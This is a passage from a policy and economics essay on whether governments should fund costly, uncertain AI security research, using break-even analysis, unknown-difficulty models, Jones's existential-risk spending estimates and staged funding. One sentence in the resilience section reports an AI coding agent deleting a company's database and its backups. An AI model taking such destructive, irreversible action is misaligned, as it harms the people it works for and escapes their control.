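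The other lesson from FutureGen is that research may need rules to succeed. Folger (2013) explains in *FutureGen* that capturing carbon makes electricity more expensive, so companies had little reason to invest in it without a carbon tax, an emissions limit or some other incentive. Congress provided more than $6 billion for carbon capture research in about five years but never put a price on carbon. NRDC's *Mourning FutureGen(erations)* drew the same conclusion, though NRDC is an environmental group that was already campaigning for mandatory limits.

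There is little evidence that governments are offering research as a substitute for rules on AI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended the research that became AI Forge and also called for removing regulations that might slow AI down, which a sceptic could reasonably compare to FutureGen. But the plan didn't justify deregulation by promising that research would make AI safe, and the administration dislikes regulation, so it would probably have opposed rules without the research. Some supporters of the research also want rules, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for both.

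Rules and research could reinforce each other in AI as well. A legislature can't sensibly require agents to resist prompt injection until there is a credible way to measure resistance, which DARPA wants researchers to invent. A requirement would then give companies a reason to use the best defences. Where good methods already exist, as the experts who met in Singapore believe they do for dealing with AI-generated images of child abuse, legislatures have little reason to wait for more research.

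### Competition for specialists

Public money may also buy less research than it seems to. Training a scientist takes years, so when a government suddenly spends more, research teams compete for the same people and pay rises. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used American wage data to show that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30–50% too high. If so, an estimated benefit of $5 for each extra dollar should be about $3.30 to $3.85.

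The size of the effect depends on how many more people enter the field when pay rises. If a 1% rise in pay attracts $\varepsilon$% more researchers, the share of a small budget increase that buys extra research is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.5$, a field whose total budget grows by 10% gets only about 3.3% more researchers, while their pay rises by about 6.7%. The higher pay benefits the researchers, but taxpayers get no extra research for it.

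When public funding raises wages, companies without that funding have to pay more too. Postrel, in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, quotes Goolsbee's example of computer manufacturers that receive no federal money but still have to pay their engineers more. If such companies respond by hiring fewer people, public research displaces private research.

Goolsbee's argument probably applies less strongly to AI specialists than their scarcity suggests, because companies dominate the market for AI researchers, whereas the federal government was a dominant buyer of defence research. If employers spent $5 billion a year on these specialists, a new $50 million programme would add 1% to the total and could raise pay by no more than about 1%. The effect might be larger in a small specialty such as backdoor detection.

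Companies can outbid governments for specialists, which is a more serious problem. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some of his staff $100 million signing bonuses, though Meta disputed his account. One such bonus would pay for 66 projects at the $1.5 million limit of AI Forge's first cycle. Few specialists get offers like that, but ordinary pay at a leading AI company is still well above what a university or government agency can offer. A public programme may therefore have trouble hiring the people most likely to succeed.

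A specialist who joins a public project gives up other work. If a researcher leaves a company's security team to spend a year on a grant-funded project that fails, the public loses the work they would have done there. No study seems to have measured how often this happens in AI security. The loss is smaller if the grant goes to someone who would otherwise have worked on making models more capable.

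Other evidence suggests that public research attracts more private research than it displaces. Energy Department grants helped small firms raise venture capital, and NIH funding led to more patents by companies. Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen tested this more directly in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, using data on industries in many rich countries and on French firms. They found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led to about 5% more privately funded research. Companies hired more research staff, so higher pay didn't account for all of the increase.

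This result is evidence against the idea that public research mainly replaces private research, though Goolsbee could still be right that some of the money goes into higher pay. The result covers many industries and may not hold in AI, where companies are already hiring almost every specialist they can find.

Training more people would ease the shortage. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, argued that governments had put too much effort into raising the demand for scientists and too little into increasing their number. Kraprayoon's proposed fellowship for young AI researchers aims to increase their number. AI Forge also helps if its university projects train students, but the projects last only one year, and a US doctorate usually takes five or more.

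## How to decide on a costly programme that may fail

A research programme that will probably fail can still be a good investment, because one success may be worth far more than the failures cost. To judge it, a funder needs to know its cost, its chance of success and the value of success. In AI reliability and security, the funder usually knows only the cost, so it has to estimate the other two and work out how wrong those estimates could be before the decision changes.

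### Expected value and break-even

The expected value of a programme is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability, all added together. Suppose a government spends $10 billion on research with a 20% chance of success. Success would cut the losses from AI failures and attacks by 5% for ten years, and failure would achieve nothing. If those losses are $L$ a year, the expected saving is

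$$0.20\times 0.05\times 10\times L=0.1L$$

The programme therefore breaks even if AI causes losses of $100 billion a year. This break-even analysis only requires a judgement about whether losses are likely to be above or below that figure, not knowledge of the true amount. The table shows the effect of changing one part of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Yearly losses needed to break even |
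|---|---|
| None | $100 billion |
| Chance of success is 10% | $200 billion |
| Chance of success is 50% | $40 billion |
| Success cuts losses by 1% | $500 billion |
| Success cuts losses by 20% | $25 billion |
| The benefit lasts five years | $200 billion |
| The benefit lasts twenty years | $50 billion |
| The programme costs $20 billion | $200 billion |
| Savings are discounted at 7% a year | $142 billion |
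| Savings are discounted at 7% and start five years late | $200 billion |

Changing several assumptions at once makes a much bigger difference. If the programme has a 10% chance of cutting losses from AI by 1% for five years, it breaks even only if those losses are $2 trillion a year. The break-even figure falls to $5 billion a year if the programme has a 50% chance of cutting losses by 20% for twenty years. A reasonable person could hold either set of assumptions, so a single figure for the programme's expected value means very little unless the assumptions are given with it.

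Known losses give some sense of scale. In 2024, Americans told the FBI they had lost $16.6 billion to internet crime of all kinds. That July, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers and cost America's 500 largest companies about $5.4 billion, by one insurer's estimate. AI would have to cause about eighteen such accidents a year for its losses to reach $100 billion. If AI caused losses of only $20 billion a year, the programme in the example would break even only if it were certain to succeed. But many losses go unreported, and the research would affect losses in the 2030s, when companies will probably rely on AI much more than now.

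In March 2026, RAND applied break-even analysis to a $10 billion national programme. Its researchers examined whether a large investment in trustworthy AI could pay off under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, according to Society Speaks' discussion page *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026). Such an analysis can identify the conditions under which the money would be well spent, but it can't establish that those conditions hold, so it doesn't prove that the programme will pay off.

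Brian Jackson and David Frelinger used similar reasoning in a 2025 RAND report on preventing and preparing for AI disasters. RAND describes the approach as working out what must be true for the benefits of prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs. According to Jackson, the report used cyber incidents, industrial accidents and natural disasters as analogies, and the disasters in its scenarios cost from millions of dollars to billions or more. How often such accidents happen matters as much as how bad they are. If a $1 billion accident happened once a year and research prevented one in ten, the research would be worth $100 million a year. If the accident happened once in twenty years, the research would be worth $5 million a year.

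Four things could change the result a lot:

- Companies might have solved the problem later without public money. If they would have been five years behind, as the review of Energy Department research assumed, a benefit that seems to last ten years lasts only five, and the losses needed to break even double.
- Other countries would share the benefit. If a quarter of the losses fall on Americans and the US government counts only those, the world's losses would have to be $400 billion a year.
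- More dependable AI could be useful in more places. If success also raised American GDP by just 0.01%, or about $3 billion a year, a 20% chance of ten such years would be worth about $6 billion, which is more than half the programme's cost.
- A bad accident could make people reject useful AI as well. Jason Matheny of RAND told Congress that a major accident could cost the United States its lead in AI, much as nuclear accidents set back nuclear power.

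Research also has by-products. A programme with even a fifth of the return that Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated for non-defence research would cover its cost, even if it made AI no more secure. A sponsor should therefore do the calculation twice, once with the by-products and once without.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

The 20% in the example was an assumption, and expert forecasts are a weak basis for improving it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician then at Oxford, suggested a starting point in *How to Treat Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2014). If nobody knows even roughly how much work a problem needs, he argues, the solution is about as likely to cost between $1 billion and $2 billion as between $10 billion and $20 billion. The chance of success then depends on the factor by which total spending grows.

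Suppose that $1 billion has already gone into a problem without solving it, and that the total cost of a solution is equally likely to fall between $1 billion and $10 billion, between $10 billion and $100 billion, or between $100 billion and $1 trillion. If total spending rises to $x$ billion, the chance of a solution is

$$P(x)=\frac{\log_{10}x}{3}$$

Raising the total by $1 billion, to $2 billion, gives a chance of about 10%. Adding another $8 billion increases that chance by only about 23 percentage points, to about 33%.

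This supports spending on neglected problems. Suppose developers have spent $1 billion on prompt injection and only $50 million on backdoors, and that a solution to either could cost up to $1 trillion. Another $10 million would then have a 0.14% chance of solving prompt injection and a 1.8% chance of solving backdoors, about thirteen times as high. Those spending figures are invented, but companies have clearly put much more effort into prompt injection than into backdoors.

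The result depends heavily on the range of possible costs. If a solution could cost at most $100 billion, raising total spending from $1 billion to $10 billion has a 50% chance of success. If it could cost up to $100 trillion, the chance is 20%. The three bands also don't have to be equally likely. Someone might give the cheapest band only a 10% chance because many able people have already looked for easy solutions, and the chance of success would then be 10%.

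A more serious flaw is the assumption that the problem has a solution at all. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no amount of money will solve it, as the mathematical results suggest for some versions of perfect security. All the chances above then halve, and each failure becomes bad news about the problem itself. After $10 billion without success, the chance that the problem is unsolvable rises to

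$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5\times\frac{2}{3}}=60\%$$

After $100 billion has been spent without success, the probability that the problem cannot be solved for less than $1 trillion reaches 75%. A funder who ignores this possibility will draw the opposite conclusion from failure, that further spending is more likely to succeed. Assuming that a solution must cost less than $1 trillion leads to the absurd result that a problem that has already absorbed $500 billion is certain to be solved by the time spending doubles again.

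History provides only a rough check on the method. An official who used the three equal bands for the AIDS vaccine would have put the chance of success at 41% as total spending rose from $1 billion to $17 billion. The vaccine effort's failure doesn't refute the method, because failure was more likely than not on that estimate and a single case couldn't refute it anyway.

Cotton-Barratt's approach also treats money as the only thing that matters. A field with only a few hundred specialists can't usefully spend ten times as much money next year. And the cost of a solution may fall while a government waits, as happened when AI companies' models made ARIA's planned £18 million purchase unnecessary. So the method is best for comparing problems or questioning a confident forecast, and governments shouldn't set budgets directly from its results.

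### Charles Jones on the value of reducing AI risk

The break-even example counted money, but some people fear that advanced AI could kill everyone. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones works out what a country should pay to reduce that risk. American policymakers often value preventing one death at about $10 million. On that basis, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If that risk is spread over twenty years, Jones finds that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk.

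That condition is crucial. In Jones's model, some of the risk may be impossible to remove, and each further dollar removes less than the one before. A simplified version shows what this does. Let $S$ be total spending, measured in years of GDP, and let $\xi$ be the share of the risk that one full year's GDP would remove. If $10 million is about 116 times GDP per head, the net benefit per person, in years of GDP per head, is

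$$116\times 0.01\times\left(1-(1-\xi)^S\right)-S$$

The table gives the best level of spending if a country spreads it over twenty years and all of the risk is removable.

| Share of the risk that one year's GDP would remove | Best yearly spending |
|---|---|
| 50% | Nothing |
| 60% | 0.3% of GDP |
| 75% | 1.7% of GDP |
| 90% | 2.1% of GDP |
| 99% | 1.8% of GDP |

The country should not spend the money if spending works badly. If spending works extremely well, the country can stop sooner, which is why the last figure is lower than the one above it. If only half the risk can be removed, the 2.1% falls to about 0.6%.

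Jones's full model supports spending at least 1% of GDP a year under most of the assumptions he considers, even if people care nothing about future generations. For the United States, that is about $300 billion a year, or thirty $10 billion programmes. He points out that Americans in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to deal with a roughly 0.3% risk of death.

By the same numbers, removing a 1% risk of death for 340 million Americans would be worth $34 trillion, so a $10 billion programme would pay for itself if it removed one part in 3,400 of that risk. Good research could plausibly do that, but nobody knows whether the original risk is 1%, and many researchers think it is far lower. Jones's calculation also covers anything that reduces the risk, including slowing AI down, so it doesn't follow that researchers could use $300 billion a year productively. With that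 much money, employers would mostly be bidding for the same specialists.

### Should a government worry about the odds?

Most people would refuse to stake their savings on a 20% chance of getting five times as much, although on average they would break even. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued in *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* (1970) that a government should usually ignore this kind of risk and look only at the average outcome. A government can divide a gamble among so many taxpayers that each one hardly notices the result.

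The $10 billion programme breaks even with a 20% chance of a $50 billion benefit. Each of 150 million taxpayers then pays about $67 for a 20% chance of $333. A fairly cautious person with $60,000 would need about 15 cents in compensation for taking that risk, which comes to $22 million across all the taxpayers. An equally cautious single investor with $100 billion would need about $1.7 billion to take on the whole risk. In general, splitting the gamble among $n$ taxpayers divides each person's share by $n$ and the compensation each needs by $n^2$, so the total compensation falls by a factor of $n$.

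Arrow and Lind assume that the programme's returns don't depend on how well the rest of the economy is doing. AI security research might be worth more than its average return if it pays off mainly when attacks have made people poorer, because it then works like insurance. It might be worth less if AI losses are highest when AI has made everyone rich. Their argument also applies only to the programme's cost, not to the disaster it is meant to prevent. Each person's share of a tax bill shrinks as more people share it, but a national power cut is just as bad for each household however many households there are. A government can therefore accept the risk of wasting $10 billion and still be very cautious about an AI catastrophe.

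Average returns are less persuasive when the chance of success is tiny. With the figures from the previous section, a $10 billion programme breaks even if it lowers the absolute chance of human extinction by one in 340,000. If the true reduction is one in 34 million, the programme returns one cent per dollar. No expert can tell these two probabilities apart, so a supporter can justify almost any programme by choosing the higher one.

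Holden Karnofsky, then of the charity evaluator GiveWell, answered such arguments in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011). He recommends combining a rough estimate with what is known about similar projects. If similar projects return $x_0$ per dollar with variance $\sigma_0^2$, and a new estimate of $x$ has an error variance of $\sigma_e^2$, the combined estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_e^2x_0+\sigma_0^2x}{\sigma_e^2+\sigma_0^2}$$

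Suppose research typically returns $5 per dollar, with a standard deviation of $5, and somebody estimates that a new programme will return $1,000, give or take $1,000. Combining the two gives an estimate of $5.02, because the $1,000 figure is so uncertain that it should hardly change anyone's mind.

This formula assumes that returns follow a bell curve, which makes a return of $1,000 practically impossible. Real research returns are much more uneven, so the formula undervalues projects that could be extraordinary. But a spectacular estimate based on guesswork still deserves a large discount.

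A simpler rule would be to ignore any chance below, say, one in a million. But the answer would then depend on how an official divides up the budget. A thousand small projects might each have a one-in-two-million chance of preventing a disaster. The rule would give them no value if the official judged them one by one, but it would count their combined chance of about one in 2,000 if the official judged them together. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that every way of treating such gambles has some consequence that most people would find hard to accept.

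A government can fund work on prompt injection or unreliable agents without resolving that paradox, because these problems already cost money and the chance of reducing them is far from tiny. If a programme is worth funding only when the calculation includes extinction, the sponsor should at least say so.

### Several approaches at once

A funder can also improve the odds by organising the programme well. If five independent approaches each have a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is

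$$1-0.8^5\approx 67\%$$

If five projects each have a 20% chance of success and all depend on the same thing being true, they succeed or fail together, and the chance that at least one succeeds is still 20%. Most real cases fall somewhere between this and full independence. Suppose five methods of finding backdoors all assume that a backdoor leaves a visible trace in a model's weights. If that assumption has a 40% chance of being right, and each method works half the time when it is, each has a 20% chance of working, but the chance that at least one works is only 39%. Five more methods of the same kind would raise it to 40%. A single method that didn't rely on the assumption would help much more.

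Richard Nelson worked out when parallel projects make sense in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts* (1961). A funder should start several projects if nobody can tell at the outset which is best, early work is cheap compared with full development, and early results help a lot in identifying the better ones. It can drop the weaker ones before the expensive stage.

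Funding several approaches improves the odds only if each gets enough money. If an approach has a 20% chance of success with the full $10 billion but only a 5% chance with $2 billion, splitting the budget among five such approaches gives a 23% chance that at least one succeeds, barely better than funding one. AI Forge's small projects are therefore little help to approaches that need huge computing budgets.

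### When to stop and when to wait

Funding in stages limits the loss when an idea turns out badly. Take the $10 billion programme again, with a 20% chance of a $50 billion benefit, so that it only just breaks even. Suppose the government first pays for a $500 million pilot that never rejects a good programme and exposes half the bad ones. The government would go on to spend the $10 billion only 60% of the time, and the expected gain would be

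$$0.20\times 50-0.60\times 10-0.5=3.5$$

or $3.5 billion. The research is no more likely to succeed, but the government has saved the cost of many failures.

Pilots also sometimes lead governments to reject programmes that would have worked. If this pilot did so for a quarter of such programmes, the expected gain would fall to $1.5 billion. A government therefore needs to know how reliably an early failure predicts that the full programme would fail.

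At ARPA-E, the US Energy Department's agency for risky energy research, programme directors review projects every quarter and can change their targets, budget or length. *Know When to Fold 'Em* (2020), a study of the agency's internal records by Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, found that directors often made such changes and that poorly rated projects were more likely to end early. This let the agency choose risky projects without paying for every one to the end. But the records can't show how many of the terminated projects would have succeeded.

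Other evidence favours patient funding. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares two ways of funding biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, funds scientists for five years, lets them change direction and reviews them leniently the first time. NIH grants are shorter and pay for a particular project. The charity's scientists produced almost twice as many papers in the top 1% for citations as similar scientists with NIH money. They also produced more papers that did badly by the scientists' earlier standards, as one would expect of people taking more risks.

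The comparison is imperfect because the charity chooses scientists it expects to do exceptionally well and funds them generously, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they could observe. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to cancel a long-term project just because its first year produced nothing.

The two findings are compatible because faults show up much sooner in some work than in other work. A skilled attacker can often break a weak defence against prompt injection within weeks, so DARPA could end a project to develop one early with little regret. A team trying to understand how a model reasons may have nothing to demonstrate for three years. Putting both on the same one-year schedule would be a mistake.

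Managers also need permission to stop a programme. The Energy Department dropped FutureGen twice, the second time after spending about $202 million, and ARIA cancelled its £18 million competition before paying anyone. ARIA's decision was cheaper partly because no employees, contractors or local politicians yet had a reason to object. A programme can make stopping easier if it publishes its conditions for continuing before it makes the first payment.

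Prizes move the risk of failure from the government to the researchers. Matheny recommended them for AI safety and security research because they pay only for results. If nobody wins, the sponsor keeps most of its money. But researchers have to cover their own costs first. Suppose a $10 million prize has a 50% chance of having a winner, and ten equally good teams enter. Each team's expected winnings are $500,000, so a team that spends more than that will lose money on average, and a small university group may not be able to spend even that much. DARPA dealt with this in its AI Cyber Challenge by giving seven small companies up to $1 million each in advance.

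A prize also needs a test that entrants can't pass by accident or by learning its quirks. Finding planted software flaws was a good subject for a prize because the organisers knew where the flaws were. A prize for an interpretability method would be much riskier, since judges could mistake a convincing explanation for a true one. For the robustness competition that S. 3336 would create, it might work to pay part of the prize at once and the rest a year later if no one has broken the system.

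### Research compared with other ways to reduce the harm

A programme that breaks even may still be a poor choice if the same money would achieve more elsewhere. If AI causes losses of $100 billion a year, a $10 billion investment that is certain to cut them by 1% for ten years has the same expected value as the research with a 20% chance of cutting them by 5%. Backups, emergency plans and ways to disconnect a faulty system are investments of the first kind. They already exist, and they reduce the damage however the AI system failed.

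Jackson bases the case for resilience on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable, whatever the safety devices, in a system where many parts interact in unexpected ways and faults spread faster than people can react. Companies are now adding fast, unpredictable AI agents to such systems. Jackson mentions an AI coding agent that deleted a company's database in April 2026, reportedly in nine seconds and along with the backups. A more reliable agent might not have done it, but a backup that the agent couldn't reach would have limited the damage, and would also limit the damage from later agents.

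Many companies have not taken such steps. In a 2026 Deloitte survey that Jackson cites, only one in five companies already using AI had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. This suggests that cheap improvements are still available, and a government should usually pay for those before it funds expensive ones that may fail. But while resilience can help a company restore a database, it cannot undo the theft of medical records or the harm done by a pandemic.

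Standards and liability rules cost the government little, though companies and their customers pay for them. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports that 24 American experts assessed various legal and policy measures for reducing the chance of an AI catastrophe and had limited optimism about most of them. This weakens the idea that a government could rely on regulation instead of funding research. However, the group was small and considered catastrophes such as biological attacks. Liability may work much better for ordinary failures, where a customer can sue a company that can pay.

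Slower deployment is the most expensive alternative, because people lose the benefits of AI along with the harm. Suppose a kind of AI agent would bring benefits of $300 billion and losses of $100 billion a year for ten years. A one-year delay costs $200 billion in lost net benefits. It is worth that only if the extra time lets researchers cut losses by more than 22% in each of the remaining nine years, since

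$$\frac{200}{9\times 100}\approx 22\%$$

If the losses were $250 billion a year instead, a delay would cost $50 billion and would pay for itself by cutting later losses by only about 2%. So slowing down makes little sense for a whole industry at once, and makes most sense for uses where the danger nearly matches the benefit and research is likely to help soon.

Getting companies to slow down is also hard. Charles Jones, quoted in Stanford GSB (2026), says AI companies keep racing because each thinks that its own restraint would change nothing and that it may be safer than its rivals. He suggests international agreements like those on nuclear weapons, and a tax on the chips used to run AI, which could pay for safety research. The tax would also slow AI a little, but it would fall on harmless uses of the chips too.

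The Institute for Progress has a narrower proposal. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest setting thresholds for when automated AI research becomes severely risky. Past a threshold, companies would have incentives to move resources from the most dangerous research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues aren't sure that even this would do more good than harm, so they look for preparations that cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared risks prove unlikely.

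Some AI security research passes that test easily. Better ways to measure how reliable an agent is would help hospitals choose software, regulators write standards and insurers set prices, whether or not AI ever becomes catastrophically dangerous. Software that stops a hijacked AI assistant from making payments would be useful as long as people use such assistants. A $10 billion attempt to prove that a general-purpose model is safe doesn't pass the test, because nearly all of its value depends on a breakthrough. A government could still fund the first stage, with several teams that don't share the same assumptions, and decide whether to spend the rest after seeing their results.
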